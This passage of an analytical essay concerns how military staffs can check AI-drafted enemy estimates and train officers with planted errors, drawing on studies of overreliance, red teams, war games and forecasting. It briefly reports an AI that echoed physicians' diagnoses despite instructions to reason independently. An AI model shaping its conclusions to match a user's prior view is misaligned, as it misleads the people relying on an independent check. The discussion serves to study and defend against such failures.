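This second step changes the estimate a lot. Suppose the staff is sure that the brigade will cross at one of the two places and at first considers them equally likely. It also thinks that a report of such an order is twice as likely if the enemy means to use the mill. Four independent reports would double the odds of a crossing at the mill four times, to 16 to 1, or 94%. One message doubles them once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. The trucks don't change the odds because they were on a road that leads to both places.

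But tracing can't show that the message was a trick. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, recall the informant code-named Curveball, whose invented account of Iraqi biological weapons work was an important part of the evidence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Good provenance could have shown how much of the evidence depended on Curveball, but not that the account was false.

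Experiments suggest that people make better use of sources than of explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine of them. They then tried again with follow-up prompts. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those they had checked its sources. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

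The researchers then ran a larger experiment on factual questions that most people can't answer from memory. They varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

Explanations can help if checking them is easy. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than working it out independently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that an AI's hints helped people when the hints narrowed a long text down to a specific claim. But in *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analysis written by a language model to an AI's recommendations made no significant difference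 to people's accuracy or to how much they relied on the AI.

The officer can easily follow a link to the fourth report and confirm that it mentions the order. Finding out who the neighbouring brigade's "multiple sources" were may take hours of calls, and the brigade may not be allowed to answer. Software that attaches a citation to every sentence would help only with the first task, and the draft would have five correct citations for a conclusion that rests mostly on one message.

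### Writing an estimate before reading the draft

An officer who has already written down a prediction, its main evidence and a level of confidence is less likely to adopt the draft's view without noticing. The staff can then examine where the two differ, but it learns little from their agreement when both used the same reports.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. These methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. The methods also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), all participants gave their own view first, and some then discussed their disagreements with the AI. Those who had these discussions accepted fewer wrong suggestions without rejecting more right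 ones.

However, *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which it mattered little whether physicians saw an AI's answer before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer, using only ordinary resources. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so following it was usually a good idea, and the researchers planted no errors that an independent view might have helped physicians catch.

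The trial also revealed influence in the opposite direction, from physician to AI, even though the researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of 29 cases where it could see that answer, compared with 3% of 29 cases where it had not seen one. An officer should therefore keep a handwritten estimate away from the model until the draft is finished, because otherwise the draft may agree with the estimate only by copying it.

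Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied what happens if the person and the AI never see each other's answers. Using 10 existing sets of decisions, on subjects such as skin lesions and fake videos, they calculated the results of accepting the answer if a person and the AI agreed, and otherwise letting a second person decide. This rule beat giving people the AI's advice in all 10 sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

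The rule worked because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. In those cases, if the first person disagreed with the AI, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer was right only 47% of the time. This suggests that some cases misled both people and the AI. The rule also did worse on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones. Predicting an enemy commander's intentions may be closer to that task than to recognising a skin lesion.

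People may also become attached to their own bad first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the AI's answer until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, evidence and confidence. The paper leaves open whether hiding the answer reduces harmful reliance or strengthens a wrong first estimate.

In the river example, an officer who reads all five reports before the draft will probably choose the mill too. A staff might get more from the method by withholding the first four reports from one officer, who would then judge only from the terrain, the enemy's habits and the trucks. That officer's estimate would be less informed, but the false message couldn't influence it. If the officer preferred the ferry landing because its banks are lower, the staff would have reason to doubt the mill.

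### Competing hypotheses and red teams

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method that American and British government handbooks recommend. An analyst lists the possible explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, an explanation with four items strongly in its favour and one strongly against it scores −2, so it ranks below one with almost no support and one mildly contrary item, which scores −1.

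Controlled tests of the method have been disappointing. In the tribe experiment, half of the 50 analysts used the method, which they had just learned. Their probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that may be due to chance. The trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian university graduates cases of graffiti by either a gang member or a street artist, with informants graded on the letter-and-number scale that NATO staffs use. The method did not make the graduates' probabilities more consistent.

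Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found that the method improved neither accuracy nor the handling of related evidence, and made probability judgments less consistent. Karvetski and Mandel reported that people using it tended to treat two completely redundant clues as independent, and did so even more when the redundancy was easier to see.

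Mandel worked on all three studies, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same 50 analysts again, so the evidence is less varied than the number of articles suggests. The tests also measured only individuals' judgments. The table may help analysts show colleagues how they reached a conclusion, but these experiments did not test that.

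For the river draft, an analyst might rate each report of the order as mildly inconsistent with a crossing at the ferry landing:

| Evidence | Crossing at the mill | Crossing at the ferry, order genuine | Crossing at the ferry, order a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reports of the order | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Trucks on the shared road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Counting the message once would change −4 to −1. The third column matters more because it ties with the first. These reports fit a trick exactly as well as they fit a real order, so the staff can't tell from them which it is. This is useful to know, but only a staff that had thought of the trick would have drawn the third column.

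An easier way to prompt that thought is to ask what the draft takes for granted. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Participants found questions about what would happen if a step changed more helpful, but these worked less well, and asking both kinds was no better. The river draft's main assumption is that the order is genuine. Writing this down gives the staff something specific to investigate, though it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

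A *red team* is a group whose job is to challenge a plan. A former member of U.S. Central Command's red team, writing in War on the Rocks, describes its work in 2012 and 2013 as finding assumptions and flawed logic before they became part of the command's war plans. An earlier example is the devil's advocacy programme that American intelligence agencies set up after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, according to Marchio (2023) in *Analytical Tradecraft*.

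In the closest controlled experiments, an AI played the challenger. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI devil's advocate made people less likely to accept wrong AI predictions but more likely to reject right ones. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI that argued against the group made at least one junior member feel less alone in disagreeing. Its effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort. Experienced officers may well do better than these systems, but a challenger who objects to everything would also object to correct predictions.

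A red team is more useful if it raises a question someone can answer. For the river draft, it might ask why the enemy sent such an important order by radio. The signals unit could check whether this brigade normally sends orders that way. If the brigade usually uses couriers, the message looks suspicious, and the staff would have evidence from a source the draft didn't use.

### Playing the plan against a simulated enemy

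A *war game* tests a plan by having an opponent, who may be an officer or a computer program, respond to it. War games can reveal practical problems, such as a reserve that can't arrive in time or a bridge that too many units need at once. They can't reveal an error that is in both the plan and the opponent's instructions.

Suppose the staff runs a simulation using the AI draft's prediction that the enemy will cross at the mill. The enemy crosses there in every run, and the friendly plan wins 180 out of 200. This 90% win rate is a fairly precise estimate of how the plan would do if the draft were right. Another 2,000 runs would make the estimate more precise but would give the staff no information about a crossing at the ferry landing.

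An officer who plays the enemy and is free to choose its moves would be much more useful. The officer notices that the friendly reserve is at the mill and crosses at the ferry landing instead. The enemy needs 90 minutes to get its first tanks across there, and the reserve needs two hours to arrive. The commander now knows the danger of guessing wrong, although a real crossing at the ferry landing is no more likely than before. Placing the reserve halfway between the mill and the ferry landing would put it within an hour of either, so the commander can reduce the danger without knowing where the enemy will cross.

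That benefit depends on the organisers accepting an inconvenient result. In the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired general commanding the enemy side sank much of the U.S. fleet early on. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. According to a review in Skeptic of Micah Zenko's book on red teams, a later report acknowledged that the ending was scripted, which limited what anyone could learn from it. The experimental evidence for war games is also weaker than for the other methods, because commanders rarely play the same plan against several independent opponents and compare the results.

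### The case for and against these checks

The main argument for these methods is that many errors in AI drafts are the kind they can catch. The section chiefs at Fort Polk found wrong unit names and march times by comparing drafts with orders and maps. Without any new information about the enemy, similar checks on the river draft correct the night from Thursday to Friday, remove the artillery battalion and reduce the probability of a crossing at the mill from 94% to 67%. A commander who prepared for Thursday would have tired troops on Friday, and drones might have spent hours searching for artillery that didn't exist. The commander might also leave the ferry landing empty if the probability were 94%, but that would be reckless at 67%.

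The main argument against checks without an independent source is that a false account can pass all of them. The enemy's message is consistent with the trucks, a second model rates it as credible, the citations are accurate, and an officer working alone reaches the same conclusion. The checks also take time that the staff could spend arranging for someone to watch the ferry landing.

Passing the checks can also make people too confident. When the 16 ChatGPT users tried follow-up prompts, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, but they changed their answers in only three. Some said they felt surer because they had checked sources or because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. Similarly, an officer might tell the commander after six checks that the estimate is "verified", although most of the checks depended on the same message.

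The danger is smaller if the officer reports what each check tested. In a briefing, the officer could say in a few seconds, "We found no errors in how the draft used its reports, but the choice of the mill depends on one intercepted message." That would give the commander a good reason to send a patrol to the ferry landing before Friday night.

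## Training exercises in which the instructor holds the answer

A staff on operations may never learn whether an intercepted order was a trick, but in an exercise the instructor wrote the order and can tell them the same afternoon. The instructor can also count mistakes, compare one class with the next, and let trainees try again with a new case. It is harder to determine *transfer*, meaning how far skill gained this way carries over to work in which nobody holds the answer.

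### Mammograms with a known diagnosis

Radiologists get slow feedback from screening because cancer is uncommon. According to *Look how far we have come*, an article on training in breast-cancer detection, rich countries have about 8 to 15 cases per 1,000 women screened, and an audit may need several years to collect enough cases to judge one radiologist.

A *test set* shortens the wait for answers. It usually contains 60 old examinations, about 20 of which show a confirmed cancer. The reader marks anything suspicious, and software shows the correct answers as soon as the reader finishes. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how organisers and experienced radiologists for PERFORMS, the British scheme, use pathology reports to mark where each tumour was. The answers therefore come from tissue evidence that the reader can't see in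 the image.

Scores on these tests are related to real performance. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers in real life scored higher than those who both found few and recalled many healthy women. This doesn't show that taking the test improves a reader's performance.

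Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, came closer to measuring improvement. They followed 41 Australian readers for two years before and two years after the year of their first test set. The median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 examinations, which could be due to chance. Twenty-eight readers improved and 13 got worse. Those who improved had started lower, at about 53 per 10,000 compared with 62 for those who got worse. This pattern could have appeared without any training, because a reader who has had two unlucky years will usually do better in the next two.

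The readers who improved had found more of the cancers in the test set (a median of 92.5%, compared with 85%) but had correctly cleared fewer of the normal cases (66.5%, compared with 83%). Some of their improvement may come from a greater readiness to recall women, but that alone wouldn't explain why they were also better at pointing to the exact place.

The 2024 study had no comparison group, but the same team had earlier compared readers who used test sets with colleagues who had never taken one. Among readers with at least 2,000 cases a year, only the test-set users improved. This is the best evidence of transfer in this field, but only 66 of the state's 135 readers had taken a test set by the end of 2018, and they may have been more motivated to begin with.

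A test set can also teach a specific lesson. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set about features that look suspicious but don't need a recall. In *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (2023), Chen, James and colleagues compared the results of 317 readers in the ordinary test rounds before and after the optional set and found that their recall rate was lower afterwards. This is transfer from one test to another, which is easier to achieve than transfer to a clinic.

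Cancer is unavoidably more common in a test set than in ordinary screening, appearing in a third of examinations rather than about one in 100. Readers who know that the set contains 20 cancers will probably look harder than usual.

### False guns in airport X-rays

Airport security uses *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag while the screener is working. If the screener flags it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was false. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

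Screeners do not know which bag is the test, so the results describe their ordinary work much better than a classroom exercise does. There is also good evidence that screeners need practice. Many objects look very different in an X-ray, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed repeated computer-based training to detect threats well. Evidence on real bombs is necessarily thin, because too few people try to carry one through a checkpoint for any airport to count the misses.

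Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some inserted pictures contain visual flaws or show implausible scenes, which could make the system less effective. Screeners might learn to spot the flaws without getting better at spotting guns.

A headquarters could copy the method by inserting false sentences into its AI drafts, but only in exercises. Doing so during real operations would be reckless. The X-ray system reveals a false gun within seconds, before anyone acts on it, whereas an invented tank battalion could get into an order, a map overlay and a neighbouring unit's summary before the person who planted it spoke up.

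### Medical students with and without AI

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried out an exercise with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical training. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, each student read a case and ranked the possible diagnoses. The students then consulted a chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

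With the AI, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Those who had done worst on their own gained the most. The ratings are more worrying, because students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy didn't change. They noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was good.

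Without a record of their first ranking, the 26 students would have known that they got the case wrong, but not that they had been closer before they asked. The exercise used one case and had no follow-up, so it doesn't show whether students handled AI any better the next time. The faculty-led discussion that Hayden and colleagues recommend holding after the exercise may matter more than the lecture, since 20 hours of instruction didn't stop physicians in the Pakistan trial from following planted errors.

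A lecture on AI also can't give beginners the medical knowledge they need to check its explanations. In another 2026 trial, by Teng and colleagues, 111 students at the same stage answered 25 clinical questions, some with misleading AI explanations. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that the misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain. According to Sketchy, a medical education company with an interest in the subject, students were less than half as accurate with misleading explanations as with none, yet felt about as confident as those who had read correct ones.

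### An hour of training for forecasters

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of political events months to a year ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team ran a randomised trial of a short training programme.

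Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained group, consistently across four years. A forecaster who would otherwise have scored 0.20 would score about 0.18 or 0.19. That gain is small for a single forecast but very good for so little training. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the programme a rare exception, because there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions.

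Some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning. Others learned to develop scenarios, which included making the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100%, examining assumptions, and considering the best and worst cases, much as an officer might do with an AI draft. Chang and colleagues did not isolate which parts of the training helped.

This result is more relevant to staff work than the others because nobody knew the answers when the forecasters made their predictions, and real events later decided their scores. However, the questions had clear outcomes, the forecasts didn't change the events, and nobody was planting evidence to fool the volunteers in particular. An hour's training can probably help an officer state probabilities better, but the tournaments were not designed to test whether it helps against deception.

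### Fighting a live opposing force

At a combat training centre, visiting units fight a resident *opposing force* that has a real plan. Rosenberger's *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3* describes how the force's subordinate commanders, after receiving the order, repeat back to the regimental commander what they are to do, when and where. A controller could record this and compare the visiting staff's enemy estimate with it.

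The U.S. Army Research Institute did something close to this in a five-day division exercise in 1991. The opposing force played from Fort Leavenworth, and a computer simulation determined the results of the fighting. Castro, Hicks and colleagues describe the exercise in *ACCES Assessment of Command and Control During a Division-Level CPX, Summer 1991* (1992). They placed 14 observers in the command posts and the exercise control centre to record what the staffs said, and compared those statements with the *ground truth*, the simulation's record of where units were and what they did.

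| What the observers scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Assessments of the enemy that were correct or "not incorrect" | 21 of 25 |
| Analyses of courses of action that were correct or "not incorrect" | 11 of 18 |
| Formal enemy assessments that covered all five required subjects | 3 of 13 |
| Incomplete or unclear reports about the enemy that the staff queried | 4 of 110 |
| Median time a plan stayed in effect | 4.2 hours |

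The score of 21 out of 25 depends on a generous definition of "not incorrect". An assessment qualified if the truth was anywhere among the possibilities the staff had considered, even if the staff thought another more likely, so a staff that listed every possibility would never be marked wrong. The score also mixed statements about the enemy's present position with predictions of what the enemy would do, so it doesn't show how often the staff read the enemy's intentions correctly.

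The division's attack still failed, because the enemy had more firepower than the staff expected. Castro and colleagues concluded that the staff had accurate information and used it badly, although the study lacked the data to trace how assessments affected plans. But the scoring also showed that more than a third of the formal enemy assessments didn't discuss combat power at all, so the staff's information may have been accurate but incomplete.

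Most errors in the analyses of courses of action were misjudgments of the division's chance of success, usually overestimates. The staffs also rarely asked for missing details about the enemy. Some of those details may not have mattered, but 4 queries in 110 is a very low rate, and an instructor can show a staff that number without arguing about what the enemy commander was thinking.

Later versions of the method dropped the generous definition but did not separate out the enemy's intentions, which Halpin (1996), in *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES)*, lists as part of the enemy's capabilities. The method needed 16 to 20 observers, and most scores were ready only several days after the exercise, when the staff had gone home. Digital message logs could now speed up much of this work.

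Even prompt scores would have a weakness, because visiting officers may become very good at predicting the resident opposing force, a single regiment in the California desert, without getting better at predicting other opponents. A visiting unit can study that regiment beforehand and question soldiers who used to serve in it.

### Exercises in which the AI supplies the enemy

Some recent exercises have used AI to play the enemy, which speeds them up but gives the instructor a weaker answer to check students against. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a one-day war game in which 32 students tested their plans against a program that generated the enemy's reactions. They completed nine turns, while a game with dice usually gets through about two. The students had two hours of instruction, including on overriding the program's output, and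 they reviewed each reaction before accepting it. But the program generated the only enemy, so there was no separate plan that could be used to confirm a student's objection.

In an exercise described by Small Wars Journal (2026), an AI system acted as a division's higher headquarters and generated updates on the enemy and on the damage done by the division's strikes. It worked partly from the division's own briefing slides, collection plan and target lists. The updates kept the exercise moving, as intended, but they would be a poor test of the division's estimate, because an enemy generated partly from a staff's own expectations may well turn up where the staff expects it.

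At the staff college, a group of students without an intelligence officer did an exercise with a better reference, since the instructor held the answer. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, report that the students had to decide from 40 scripted messages which of five enemy plans was under way. They entered each message into Claude, which kept a running assessment. By the end, Claude put the chance of an envelopment at Lop Buri at 60% to 65% and the chance of an attack at Tak Fa at 30% to 35%. The students thought the heavy bridging equipment on the Tak Fa route deserved more weight than Claude had given it. They left the disagreement unresolved so they could use later messages to see who was right.

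That is a very good design for practising verification, but it also needs a comparison of both assessments with the plan that the exercise writers had in mind. Noll and McConnell do not give that plan or make the comparison. Making it over a dozen classes would show the college how often students are right when they overrule the AI.

### Battles that have already happened

Captured documents often show what the enemy commanders in a historical battle intended. An instructor could give a class the reports that Allied staffs had in mid-December 1944, shortly before the German offensive in the Ardennes surprised them, and ask for an enemy estimate.

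The class may know how the battle ended, and a language model almost certainly does, because its training text included many accounts of it. The model could draft an estimate that warns of an attack through the Ardennes and cites the right evidence, as historians have done since. Trainees would check the draft, find it excellent, and learn to trust the model on a question where its skill is unproven. In CAE's simulation, a model that had read the scenario files similarly revealed threats in advance.

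Changing the names, dates and map makes a historical battle harder for the model to recognise. The instructor can then ask the model which battle the reports resemble. The disguise has failed if it names the Ardennes, but may also have failed if it names nothing, since a model can draw on a pattern without naming it. As a stricter test, the instructor can rewrite the reports to point to an attack 100 kilometres further north and ask for a new draft. If that draft still predicts an attack in the Ardennes, the prediction comes from the training data. Battles fought after the model's training ended avoid the problem, though the enemy's plans for those are usually still secret.

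The choice of cases can also mislead students. Instructors like battles in which a staff was badly surprised, and a class that studies five of them may conclude that the unlikely option is usually the right one. Sectors that stayed quiet rarely become famous case studies. A fair set would include several of those, and some cases in which the enemy did the obvious thing.

### Drafts with planted errors

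The river draft from the previous section could serve as an exercise almost unchanged. The instructor knows that the brigade will cross at the ferry landing, and gives trainees the five reports and the draft. By reading carefully, trainees can find the draft's own errors, such as the wrong night and the invented battalion.

The false message is the reason to run the exercise, because trainees can't detect it by reading the reports, as they can the other errors. The instructor therefore also writes down what a patrol would see at the mill and at the ferry landing, allows each trainee one patrol, and reveals the result only to those who ask. A trainee who corrects the date and removes the battalion but sends nobody to the river will still be fooled by the false message. The exercise supplies the independent reference that the reports lack and teaches trainees to look for one.

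The score has to include both the errors an officer catches and the sound statements the officer challenges. Suppose a draft has 40 statements, six of them wrong. One officer flags 10 statements, catching five of the errors and challenging five sound statements. Another flags all 40, which catches all six errors but also challenges 34 sound statements, and the staff still don't know which statements are wrong.

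### Planted errors and natural ones

A serious objection to these exercises is that trainees may learn to spot the instructor's mistakes and not the machine's. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had rehearsed false airspeeds near the ground but did not recognise them at 35,000 feet, and airport screeners may learn what the test images inserted into their scans look like. An instructor in a hurry will change a date or add a battalion, because those errors are easy to plant. A model's own errors may be subtler, such as summarising a cautious report as a firm one.

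The best answer is to replace some of the planted errors with natural ones. If an exercise has a complete record of what the enemy did, instructors can give the exercise's reports to an AI system, ask for an enemy estimate, and compare the estimate with the record. Every difference is an error the system made on its own, including those no officer noticed. The errors that section chiefs caught at Fort Polk are also useful, but a collection of them leaves out the ones the chiefs missed. Instructors would have to update the collection, since next year's model will make different mistakes.

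Natural errors also make it possible to test properly whether the training transfers. One class practises on planted errors while another spends the same hours on ordinary staff work, and both then review drafts containing only natural errors. If the first class finds no more of them than the second, the objection is right and the training needs changing.

The frequency of errors is harder to imitate. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error, a trainee who reviews 10 drafts has about a 60% chance of seeing none. The exercise therefore has to contain far more errors than real work does, just as test sets contain far more cancers than routine practice does. Instructors can reduce the effect of this difference by including some clean drafts and telling trainees the real rate. The training may still have some benefit despite the difference, since Manzey's students were more careful after seeing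 the aid fail, at least for a few hours.

### Skills an instructor can score

Verification is several skills, and an exercise can score most of them without anyone deciding what an enemy commander intended.

| Skill | What the trainee does | What the instructor counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing sources | Works out how many original observations lie behind a draft | Matches with the instructor's own list |
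| Spotting contradictions | Marks statements that conflict with each other or with a report | Errors found, and sound statements wrongly marked |
| Turning a prediction into observable signs | Lists what someone would see, where and when, under each enemy plan | Signs that really differ between the plans |
| Asking for new collection | Chooses where to send a limited number of patrols | Requests whose answers could have changed the estimate |
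| Stating confidence | Puts probabilities on many small predictions | The Brier score |

The third skill is easy to get wrong. In the river draft, a trainee gets no credit for listing trucks on the road that leads to both crossings, because the trucks could be headed for either one. Engineers measuring the banks at the ferry landing would be a better choice, since a brigade bound for the mill has little reason to measure there except as a feint.

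A trainee who sends the patrol to the ferry landing has still made a good request if fog hides everything, so the instructor should score the request and not the report that comes back. But the instructor can score confidence only by comparing predictions with results. An officer who makes 10 small predictions a day in a five-day exercise will have made 50, enough to reveal serious overconfidence but not a slight bias.

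The first two skills are the closest to what staffs already do, and a trainee could master both and still have no defense against a false report. The third and fourth deal with false reports directly, but staffs may be unable to use them in real operations when the drones are busy or the weather is bad.

### The part of intent that stays unscored

An exercise can score a prediction of intent because the opposing commander has a plan, and the staff either named it or didn't. If the answer in the staff college exercise had been Tak Fa, Claude's assessment would have pointed to the wrong place. But an outcome with a 30% to 35% probability should happen about one time in three, so it would take many exercises to tell a poor assessment from an unlucky one.

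Sometimes the enemy has not yet chosen a plan. Claude's final report suggested that the enemy might be ready to exploit success on either route and would reinforce whichever attack broke through first. If a real commander thought that way, the right answer on the day of the estimate would be "undecided", which would be marked wrong if the answer key allowed only one of five plans.

Instead of scoring a trainee's judgment of enemy intent against a single outcome, instructors could give the same enemy position to 20 officers and ask each to command it. If 12 cross at the mill and eight at the ferry landing, then 60% is a good estimate of the chance that the enemy will cross at the mill. The instructors can mark a trainee's estimate of 95% as too high, even though most of the officers chose the mill.

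The 20 officers who play the enemy all went to the same schools. They have never served under the enemy's superiors, and they won't be shot or dismissed if the crossing fails. The exercise therefore measures how well a trainee predicts colleagues who are pretending to be the enemy. No instructor can mark how far those colleagues differ from the real commander across the river.
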